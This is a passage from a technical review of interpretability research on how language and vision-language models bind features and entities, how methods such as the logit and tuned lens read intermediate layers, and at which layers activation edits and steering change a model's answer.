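In gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with 26 layers, binding information built up at the last token over layers 16 to 18. After that the last token held the answer itself.

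The third row can't distinguish a copied pointer from a copied answer, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't output "cod", as expected if the activations held a pointer, since the original text had no "cod" to retrieve. When they patched one layer later, the model did output "cod".

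With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it indicated, so the model seems to have represented the position only roughly. The reflexive and lexical mechanisms are more precise and compensate for this. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when it was the last. An edit along Dai and colleagues' ordering direction should therefore be less reliable for the tenth of 20 boxes than for the first, although none of these studies tested this directly.

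Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this description into a formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups P, L and R, the score of group i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L) × [i = L] + w_ref(R) × [i = R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on where P is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms each add a spike at a single group. They fitted the weights and the width to part of their data and compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on the rest.

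The agreement averaged 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The measure compares whole distributions, each averaged over many patches, so this doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. Giving every group the same probability scores 0.50, and the older account, in which the model uses position alone and always gets the position exactly right, scores only 0.44. Allowing the position to be imprecise improves the agreement considerably, since replacing the bell curve with a spike lowered it to 0.85.

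The same overall pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and it held when the researchers varied the wording. Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups had a larger effect. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

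All of these percentages come from experiments that deliberately put the model's mechanisms in conflict. When two mechanisms pointed to the same group, the model consistently gave that group's answer.

### When the facts change, or one token has to serve two bindings

When a text says that two boxes have swapped contents, a model could update its record immediately or keep the old record and account for the swap when asked. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested this in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, using texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, followed by an instruction to swap the contents and a question about Box R.

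Their interchange interventions in Gemma-2-9B support the second possibility. In the later layers, information about the sock went directly from the sock's first mention to the last token. Information about the boxes travelled separately, through the swap instruction and the question. Patching the last token also had a stronger effect than patching the end of the swap instruction. The model seems to leave "sock goes with S" unchanged and redirect the question from R to S when it answers.

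Oh and Demberg also narrowed this down to particular attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information between tokens. Only 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. When the researchers replaced only which positions one group of these heads attended to, the model's output shifted strongly towards the object at the new location, but hardly at all towards an object that appeared only in the other text. This suggests that the group selects a location and doesn't carry the object's name. There may therefore be no updated record at the swap instruction that someone could edit to change the model's answer about Box R.

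A probe could easily mislead someone about which token to edit. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and longer descriptions. A probe could recover both Alice's and Bob's traits from the tokens describing Bob, using a separate set of directions for each. When the model had to name the tall character, patching the information about Alice at Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, but patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer. The model did rely on the information about Alice at Bob's tokens for questions such as "Who came after Alice?"

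Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote sentences that put two bindings on a single word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who prepares what, and several much larger models often got it wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even on the combined sentences. Either they can store two usable bindings at one token or they have a way around the problem. The experiment doesn't show which, because it measured only the models' answers.

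### The same layer at different tokens

The studies that edited one layer at a time found effects at quite different depths, partly because they edited different tokens. The figures below come from Dai et al. (2024), Gur-Arieh et al., and Prakash et al.

| Model | Where the edit was | Layers where it worked | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Box letter in the final phrase | 7–15 | 0.22–0.47 |
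| gemma-2-2b-it | Entities in the text (reflexive) | 6–12 | 0.23–0.46 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | Entities in the text (positional and lexical) | 12–19 | 0.46–0.73 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | Last token | 16–18 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Characters and containers in the story | 20–34 | 0.25–0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Drinks in the story | 33–38 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Last token, before it holds the answer | 34–52 | 0.43–0.65 |

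The general order is consistent, with the model writing the binding at the entities and attributes as it reads them and retrieving it later at the last token. Information passes through the word in the question on its way to the last token. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to that word in layers 11 to 16 of gemma-2-2b-it, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 8% when they also blocked attention to the token just after that word.

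But the layer ranges overlap, so the layer number alone doesn't determine what an edit changes. At layer 36 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an edit at the drink tokens changes the addresses, and an edit at the last token changes the pointer. Either edit alone can change the answer from coffee to beer. Making both should leave the answer as coffee, if they cancel as Feng and Steinhardt's edits did.

There can also be layers where no edit at a single place works. In another version of the stories, Prakash and colleagues added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other. Patching that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. They suggest that by layer 24 the model has already made separate copies of the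 address and the pointer, so if only one is changed, the two no longer match. A sweep at either place alone would have missed the link between layers 24 and 31, even though the model was using it there.

The choice of token to edit also affects how many answers change. Moving a tag from France to Thailand changes the answer to any later question about where Alice lives, if the model uses the tag to answer it. Editing the pointer at the last token changes only the answer the model is about to give.

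## Finding where vision models bind features, and why they misbind

A vision transformer, the usual kind of image encoder, cuts a picture into a grid of small patches and gives each patch its own token. It therefore has to bind features even when they are in the same place, like the colour and shape of a red square. A patch from the middle of the square shows only red, not the shape. To represent a red square, the encoder has to combine information from the object's patches and keep it separate from the rest of the picture. Each patch can attend to every other patch, so, unlike in language models, the order of the tokens doesn't limit where a link can appear.

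### Which patches belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patches show the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. For patches with activations x and y, their most accurate probe computed

p = σ((W₁x) · (W₂y) + b)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that reduce each patch's activations to a shorter list of numbers. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies one patch's activations by the other's.

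A linear probe can only add a score for patch x to a score for patch y, which is a poor way to detect whether they belong to the same object. If an encoder marked the patches of one object with +1 and those of another with −1, multiplying two marks would give +1 for the same object and −1 for different objects. Adding them would give 2 or −2 for the same object and 0 for different objects, so no single cut-off would separate the two cases.

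In the photographs that Li and colleagues used, always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. They compared four encoders of the same size:

| Encoder | What it learned to do in training | Best probe accuracy | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% | 0.39 |
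| CLIP | Match images to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| Masked autoencoder | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

In DINOv2-Large, the signal appeared in the middle layers and peaked at layer 18 of 24. In CLIP and the supervised encoder, accuracy was similar across layers, so the location of each peak is not very informative. The masked autoencoder scored barely above the baseline. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce a strong signal, and Li and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the training objective. That is plausible, though the encoders also differed in their training data.

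Li and colleagues also made a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches that looked alike, and in the middle layers it grouped them by individual object. By the last layer, it grouped the identical cars as one object. Each patch's position also became much harder to read at layer 21. They suggest that the encoder uses position to tell objects apart and later discards it. An edit meant for only one of two identical objects may therefore have to be made at an earlier layer than the one where the probe does best overall.

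To see whether the encoder uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of the layer 18 activations that the probe reads and shuffled it between patches. They then trained a simple classifier to outline individual objects. Its outlines overlapped the true ones by 28.2%, compared with 35.1% without the shuffling, and the encoder also did worse on its training objective. But this test assumes that the probe cleanly separates binding from features, and Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

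### Measuring binding in bits

Knowing which patches belong together isn't the same as knowing that the square is red. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured the second kind of knowledge. They define binding information as

binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O lists which combinations of features are in the picture, Z is the model's activations, and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that a picture is equally likely to show a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle. The features are the same in both cases. Activations that settle which picture it is hold one bit of binding information, while activations that only list the features hold none. In richer pictures, knowing the features rules out some combinations, so Huang and colleagues also report a version that subtracts the information about features.

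They tested the last layer of DINOv2-Large on pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Many encoders have a summary token, an extra token that represents the whole image, and they compared it with the full set of patches:

| Activations | Probe | Share of binding information | Share after subtracting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
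| All patches | Attention with a quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The two summary-token rows describe the same activations. Someone who used only a linear probe would have concluded that the summary token contained almost no information about binding beyond the features themselves. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier work describing CLIP as a "bag of words", which registers features without binding them, relied mainly on linear probes.

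Given all the patches, the probe first selected those most useful for detecting a particular object. When the object was present, the patch with the most weight was almost always on it. So the information appears to be at the object's location, and much of it is lost when the encoder summarises the image in one token. Vision-language models usually receive all the patches, which should help them, though they may not use all the information a probe can extract.

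Huang and colleagues also prove that a layer's full activations can't hold more binding information than the previous layer's, or than the image itself. A raw photograph already shows which object is red. With depth, this information becomes easier for a particular kind of probe to read, so the layer where binding "appears" depends partly on the probe.

### Failures with several objects

A vision-language model passes the encoder's patches through a projector, which converts them into vectors that a language model can process alongside text. Even if the encoder preserves the bindings, the language model still has to retrieve the right ones.

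*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane et al., 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on visual search. These models are now several generations old, so their error patterns matter more than their error rates. All four were perfect at spotting a green circle among red ones, however many there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially with more.

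The mistakes depended on which features the objects shared, as well as on how many objects there were. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The first two share a colour and the last two share a shape, so a model could easily recombine their features into a yellow X. The models made more mistakes in describing pictures with more of these triplets.

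In a counting task, the models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem as well. But swapping the colours of two identical objects changes nothing, so the mistakes with identical objects can't be binding errors in the sense used here. The models may have had trouble keeping the objects separate.

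In a task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4V correctly identified all the features 85% of the time when the pairs were in one image, and every time when each pair was in a separate image.

### Locations as indices

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. They gave the model a picture of several objects and a caption that described all but one, and had it finish the caption. At the last token, the undescribed object's location became readable first, most clearly at layers 19 and 20, followed by its colour and shape at layers 23 to 27.

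Assouel and colleagues used two interchange interventions to test whether the model first finds a location and then fetches the features there. In the first intervention, the original picture had object A on the left and object B on the right, and a second picture had them swapped. The caption had already mentioned A, so the next word should have been B's colour. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token from the run on the second picture into the run on the original. A head that carried B's colour would leave the answer unchanged. A head that carried the location "left" would make the model read the colour on the left of the original picture, which was A's. The heads that pushed the model towards A's colour were mainly in layers 18 to 21.

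For the other intervention, they left the locations alone and replaced B with a new object, C. This time, heads mainly in layers 21 to 27 pushed the model towards C's colour, as expected if these heads carry the features themselves. The sequence resembles the lookbacks in language models, with a location as the pointer. In further tests, they found an earlier stage in which the model computes the locations of the objects the caption has already described.

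| What the model does | Where | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the locations of objects already in the caption | Caption tokens | 5–15 | 0.18–0.54 |
| Works out the location of the missing object | Last token | 18–21 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Fetches the features at that location | Last token, reading from the image patches | 21–27 | 0.75–0.96 |

Assouel and colleagues could also redirect the model by editing the image patches. They estimated how the patches' keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide which tokens to read, differ on average between two locations. Then they added that difference to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. When they made this edit from layer 21 onwards and asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the other shape's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. The edit was far less effective before layer 21, and also when they applied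 it to every layer.

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi found in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* that objects in an image can also carry tags that link them to text, like the binding IDs in language models.

When many of the objects shared colours and shapes, the location signal was weaker and the model made more mistakes. To test whether the weak signal caused the mistakes, Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's activations at layer 18 with average activations from pictures where the missing object was in the same place but the objects shared few or no features.

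| Grid of objects | Few or no shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so a poor location signal seems to cause many of the mistakes. The replacement isn't a practical repair, because the experimenter has to know where the missing object is to choose the right average. The results also come from one model and tidy grids of shapes.

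### Interference between objects that share features

Shared features may weaken the signal because similar objects have overlapping representations, which interfere when a model processes them together. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found such overlap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its activations for a red T were more similar to those for a red L and a green T than to those for an object that shared neither feature. When the model searched for a target among 49 other objects, its attention went mostly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

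They then trained one copy of the model to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering, and another to answer immediately. Both were nearly perfect at finding a single target. When the picture contained several copies of the target, which should make the search easier, only the model that wrote down the objects first remained accurate. It also put less attention on the distractors and more on the target.

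The coordinates themselves seem to help, not just the extra text. In a counting task, models that wrote dots in place of the coordinates, or gave each description before its coordinates, did worse. In Molmo-7B, which had already been trained to point, Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. This pushed the model towards writing the second object's coordinates, most strongly at layer 19. Pointing also gets around a limit of a single forward pass, in which late layers can't send information back to early ones. Once the model has written a coordinate, the next pass can use it from the first layer.

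Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) related overlap to errors more directly in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They studied image tokens as they enter the language model in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. For each combination, such as a purple heart, they computed a concept vector by averaging the activations of the relevant patches and subtracting the overall average. The cosine similarity between two concept vectors measures how closely their directions agree, with 1 meaning the same direction.

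In a search task, Savietto and colleagues scored each picture by the highest similarity between the target and any distractor. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. However, they grouped the trials by similarity and correlated the group averages, which hides the variation between trials and makes the relationship look stronger. The similarity also depended mostly on whether two objects shared a feature, so the result adds little to the finding that shared features make search harder.

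Another of their tasks gives better evidence that the vectors themselves matter. The models had to choose which of several colours was closest to a new one. Similarity between concept vectors predicted the models' confidence better than distance on a colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66. But this task doesn't require binding colours to shapes.

Savietto and colleagues also used the vectors for steering. To turn a red square (A) into a blue triangle (B), they changed every image token h to

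h' = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

This intervention removes A's direction from each token and adds the same amount of B's, so tokens with little of A's direction barely change. It counted as a success only if the model stopped reporting A, started reporting B and still reported a third object, C. It succeeded 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL, 75% in Gemma 3 and 36% in InternVL2.5. With directions from the basic probes, it succeeded at most 2% of the time, even though those probes detected the objects with at least 98% accuracy.

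The test of side effects was easy to pass because C never shared a colour or shape with A or B. The pictures did contain other objects that shared a feature with A, such as a red circle, but the test didn't measure whether the model still identified them correctly. The intervention also replaced a whole object rather than moving red from the square to the circle. Successful steering shows that the directions affect what the model reports, but it doesn't show that their overlap causes the model's mistakes. A more direct test would be to reduce the overlap and check whether the model made fewer mistakes.

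There is a theoretical reason to expect some interference. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, studied a simplified system that treats any two items as either similar or dissimilar. Let b be the fraction of all possible items that it treats as similar to a given one. If it sees n items at once and has to say which of them matches a probe item, its chance of being right is

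p = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (n × b)

With b = 0.5, this gives 75% for two items, 47% for four and 20% for ten. A smaller b makes matching more reliable, but as b approaches zero, the system can no longer judge which of two items is closer to a new one. The overlap that helps it generalise therefore also makes it confuse items. The formula covers picking out whole items, so it doesn't give the rate at which a system will attach a colour to the wrong shape.

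### How far the comparison with people goes

People and models show several of the same patterns. Both find single features easily in a crowd, but combinations get harder to find as the number of objects grows. The measures differ, however, since Treisman and Gelade measured people's search times and Campbell and colleagues measured models' accuracy. How close objects are to each other may also matter in both. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model described one cell of a grid puzzle as "a triangle with an X inside", combining parts of two neighbouring cells. Giving the model the cells as separate images made such errors much rarer.

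It is less clear how many of the models' errors are binding errors, because Campbell and colleagues scored descriptions by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct each one. This measure combines swapped colours, invented colours and missed objects.

The yes/no search task has a different problem, which is that a wrong "yes" is ambiguous. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes between reporting an object that isn't there and giving a real object another object's attribute. A model that reports a purple heart in a picture of a purple star and a blue heart could be making either mistake. Savietto and colleagues reported misses and false alarms separately, and they included pictures in which no distractor shared a feature with the target. Those pictures give a baseline for false alarms, but they don't test whether a model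 says yes whenever it notices purple. Testing that would take pictures with purple shapes and no hearts, like the displays Treisman and Schmidt used to separate swaps from misperceived colours.

In the caption task, the pictures with many shared features contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so any answer built from those colours and shapes named an object in the picture. If the model combined one object's colour with another's shape, the answer would look the same as one that repeated an object from the caption. The four-option colour question, with a correction for guessing, would avoid these problems, but none of these studies used it.

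Even if models and people made exactly the same errors, that wouldn't establish a shared mechanism. The formula from Nurisso and colleagues doesn't depend on any assumptions about brains or transformers, and it predicts that confusion increases with the number of items in both. Checking objects one at a time would also reduce confusion from almost any source, so the success of pointing doesn't show that models and people misbind for the same reason.

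Ashby and colleagues proposed that people register features correctly but are unsure where they were, and the weak location signal in Qwen2-VL-7B loosely resembles that uncertainty. However, people in those experiments saw a display briefly and had to report it from memory. Qwen2-VL-7B could still read every image patch while it answered, and part of its difficulty was selecting which location to read.

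## Tracking when a concept forms and when the model commits

Researchers have three ways to look for the layers where an edit would come too early or too late. They can compare activations for and against a concept at each layer to see where the two groups separate, convert each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, or make the same change at each layer to see where it stops affecting the output. These methods often point to different layers in the same model, and only the last tests whether a change still works.

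### Separation curves

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry measures how well a layer separates texts that express a concept from texts that don't:

S = ‖m_A − m_B‖ / √((V_A + V_B) / 2)

The numerator is the distance between the two groups' mean activations. V is the variance within a group, summed over every component of the vector.

In the earlier toy example, the means for joyful and neutral sentences were (5, 4) and (2, 2), which are √(3² + 2²) = 3.61 apart. The variance is 1 + 1 = 2 for the joyful sentences, (4, 3) and (6, 5), and 1 + 0 = 1 for the neutral ones, (1, 2) and (3, 2). The average variance is 1.5, so S = 3.61 / √1.5 = 2.94. If a later layer doubled every number, the means would be twice as far apart, but S would still be 2.94 because the spread would also double.

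S is only a rough guide to how well a probe would do, because it counts spread in every direction equally. Spread along the line between two groups' means can make them overlap, while the same amount of spread at right angles to that line leaves them easy to tell apart, yet S is the same in both cases.

Henry calculated S at every layer of 35 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, for seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Each concept had 250 pairs of texts, and the activations came from the last token of each text. Henry then divided each curve at its low points into pieces with one peak each, called Concept Allocation Zones. Each concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, credibility had a small peak at layer 9 and its main one at layer 45, while causation had a single zone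 that covered the whole network.

The regions cover every layer by design, so a layer being inside one means little. The number of regions also depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Lowering that threshold from 10% of the curve's maximum to 0.5% raised the total for the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL from 7 to 10.

Where a concept had both an early and a late peak, Henry took the direction between the group means at each of the two layers and compared them. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The early and late directions are related but mostly different, so a steering vector from the early peak would probably be a poor substitute for one from the late peak. The comparison covers only 34 combinations of concept and model, with as few as four models for the concept of credibility.

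*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) found that a concept's direction also changes within a region. The similarity between its directions at the region's first and last layers averaged 0.285, far below the 0.970 that estimation error alone would produce. It is unclear whether the early and late directions are two separate representations or one that turns gradually.

### The failed prediction about where to intervene

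Before running the analysis, Henry predicted that removing a concept in the middle of a formation region would give the most suppression for the least damage to everything else. Henry removed a concept at a layer by deleting the part of each activation vector along the concept's direction, then measured how much separation was left at the last layer.

The prediction failed. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removing a concept worked about equally well over a wide range of layers and did the least damage in late ones, so the best place to intervene was after the region. The choice of layer mattered more in the Qwen and Gemma models. Henry's larger follow-up, with 17 concepts, found some support for using the regions to choose where to intervene, but not for intervening at their peaks.

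Henry proposes that the first group of models encodes concepts redundantly, so that a direction persists through many layers, while the second encodes them sparsely, with the usable signal concentrated near a peak. If that's right, someone planning an edit would want to know which kind of model they have before putting much effort into choosing a layer. But the first group is also older, and other differences between the groups could explain the result. Henry also hasn't shown that you can tell which kind a new model is from its separation curve.

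The paper's second version, from August 2026, retracts several claims made in the first version in May. The first version reported that concepts form in a similar order in different models, with a typical rank correlation of 0.47. Henry couldn't reproduce that result. The new figure is 0.05 if a concept's main region is defined as the one with the highest overall score, and 0.43 if it is defined as the one with the tallest peak. The first version also described the change from early to late directions as abrupt. Henry withdrew that claim after finding that directions didn't reliably turn at the boundaries between regions. None of the paper's seven predictions is now confirmed.

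The texts are another weakness, since a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all of them. When human raters checked a later set of texts, some pairs also turned out to contrast opposites. The moral valence pairs, for example, contrasted good with bad, so they measured the difference between the two rather than whether a text was about morality.

These tests removed directions geometrically and didn't steer behaviour, which is their biggest limitation for anyone choosing where to steer. Deleting the direction between two group means removes the distance between them at that layer by definition, so only the effect on later layers is informative. In a small behavioural test, deleting a concept's direction changed the models' next-token predictions, but deleting it at a peak was no more effective than a matched control.

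### The logit lens

A language model gets its next-token scores by multiplying its final vector by a matrix, W. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

scores at layer l = W × norm(h_l)

Here h_l is the activation vector at layer l, and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before the final step. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. When GPT-2 read the words "model with 175", its favourite continuation partway through was "million", and its final choice was a comma. (The real text continued with "billion".)

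A word can be missing from this readout even when the model has the information needed to produce it. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 read a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". It correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The earlier layers must have kept some record of it in a form that the lens didn't show.

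The lens also assumes that every layer uses the same format as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions for some models, and added a learned translation for each layer:

scores at layer l = W × norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

Training adjusts A_l and b_l so that the predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), this raised the share of correct top predictions at layer 7 of a 12-layer model from 17.0% to 24.6%.

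A model's early guesses are mostly temporary. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that over 75% of its top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those guesses. Gupta and colleagues call them statistical guesses by the model. But common tokens are the safest prediction from any layer that holds little information, so a tuned lens would produce them there anyway, and the guesses may come partly from the lens.

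Even a sensible early prediction can disappear before the output. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used the logit lens on two small models completing rhymes. In Gemma 2 2B, rhyming words appeared at layer 14 and lasted to the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, they appeared at layers 11 to 14 but were gone by the last layer, 15, and the model rhymed unreliably.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines the settling depth as the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same, which allows for such reversals. If the top tokens at layers 0 to 5 are "the", "red", "blue", "red", "red" and "red", then "red" first appears at layer 1 but settles at layer 3. The settling depth describes a run without edits, so an edit at layer 4 might still change the answer.

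The same caution applies to preferences that settle during a text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* found that the model's preferred answer often settled 17 to 31 tokens before the model stated it, but in a small pilot, steering could still shift the preference.

The lens works best for concepts with an obvious word, such as "red" or "Paris". It works less well for concepts like credibility, which a text can express without any particular next token.

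### From word pieces to words

A language model receives many words in several pieces and has to join them before it can use the whole word's meaning. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes early evidence of this from neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model had received as "Libert" and "arian". Researchers have since studied the process in Llama2-7B with both readouts and interventions, so it is a useful case for comparing the two methods.

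Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words that are normally single tokens into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then used a version of the logit lens that decodes the current word instead of the next one. At the last piece, it recovered the original word with high accuracy from layer 8 of 32, peaking at over 80% at layer 15.

Researchers took words that are always split into several tokens and put the last token's activations into a new prompt designed to make the model repeat the word. The model repeated the most words, 64%, when the activations came from layers 5 to 7. For about 23% of the words, it failed whichever layer the activations came from.

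In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that interventions worked much earlier. They compared pairs of split words that share their last piece, such as "po" + "or", which the model assembled well, and "err" + "or", which it assembled badly. They copied activations at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run, then measured how close the result came, at layer 30, to the model's activations for the unsplit word "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, copying only the output of attention at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap.

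Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, copying attention's output at layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring over information about the first piece, and the feed-forward network seems to combine that information with the last piece.

When Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, they closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two pieces and by layer 6 for words split into six. Kaplan and colleagues' lens didn't recover split words reliably until layer 8. The two results are compatible, because by layer 2 the activations may contain everything later layers need to build the word, but not yet in a form the lens can decode.

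The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. For two-piece words, closing 80% of the gap took 1 to 5 layers in models whose attention uses relative positions, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Their method needs words that can also be given to the model whole, so it leaves out rare names and technical terms that are always split into pieces. Still, edits to a name that is split into pieces should probably target the last piece after these early layers, because before then its activations may represent only a fragment of the name.

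### When a change stops working

Models trained on the board game Othello provide a clear example of commitment. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small 8-layer transformers to predict legal moves in pairs of similar games. In one pair, the games had the same rules, but the second scrambled the names of the squares. The model represented the board in almost the same way for both games, except that one game's activation vectors were a rotated version of the other's.

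Chawla and colleagues estimated this rotation from matching positions in the two games. They then gave the model moves from the first game, rotated its activations at one layer, and scored its predictions against the second game's names. A score of 1 meant ideal predictions and 0 meant random guessing. With no rotation, the model scored −2.9 because it confidently predicted moves under the wrong names. Rotating at any single layer from 1 to 7 brought the score close to 1 throughout the game. Rotating at layer 8 gave a high score for the first prediction, but the score fell as the game continued.

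This is because layers after the rotation can still use the rotated board to work out the legal moves. After layer 8, the model only converts its final vector into scores, so a rotation at that layer can do little more than rename a prediction the model has already made. However, Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to all the layers together and note that it fits the later ones less well. A rotation fitted to layer 8 alone might have done better.

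They also trained models on pairs of games with different rules and tried to steer the models from standard Othello towards the other game after moves that were legal in both.

| The other game | Change to the activations | Where it worked | Where it was weak or had little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambles the names of the squares | Rotation | Layers 1–7 | Layer 8, as the game went on |
| Flips only the outermost trapped pieces | Steering vector | Layer 5 | Layers 1–4 and 6–8 |
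| Deletes trapped pieces | Steering vector | Layers 2–3 | Layer 5 |

For the game that flips fewer pieces, a probe at layers 5 to 8 could identify which game the model was predicting with about 90% accuracy. Steering worked only at layer 5, even though the probe could still read the choice in later layers.

The model trained with the piece-deleting game committed earlier, probably because its two games overlap so little. Of 20 million random piece-deleting games, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves, so tracking both boards would rarely have improved the model's predictions. Steering at layer 2 partly restored the neglected board, raising the accuracy of a probe for it at layer 5 from 67% to 77%. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact layers may not be reliable. But the point of commitment does depend on which game is paired with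 Othello, even with the same architecture and the same kind of edit.

A model can also commit to a type of answer before it commits to a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues took activations from Pythia-6.9B while it was labelling text as positive or negative, and copied them into a run in which it was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied activations into the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied them into the later layers. In normal runs on these questions, the four letters reached the top of the tuned lens's token ranking by the middle layers, and the leading letter kept changing after that.

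An intervention may fail because it comes too early. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) patched activations between runs on two game boards with different best moves. When the token position where the model gives its answer was patched at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without patching. The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21, presumably because later layers could still read the original board from other tokens.

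An intervention may also fail because the method is wrong for the concept. Jacopin tried six standard methods to change a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and activation patching, and none produced the intended word. Jacopin then used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's computation into simpler features. Suppressing the features for "-out" rhymes and adding one for "around" at the final prompt token raised the probability of "around" to 46%. Doing the same at any earlier token left that probability near zero. Someone who tried only the six standard methods could have wrongly concluded that the model had already committed to its rhyme.

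The strength of an edit also matters. When Jacopin steered the same models on factual questions, the next one or two layers largely cancelled small pushes, while larger ones changed the answer. A claim about when a model commits should therefore specify the edit's type, strength and location, and for diffusion models the denoising step too.

### Why separation shows neither binding nor commitment

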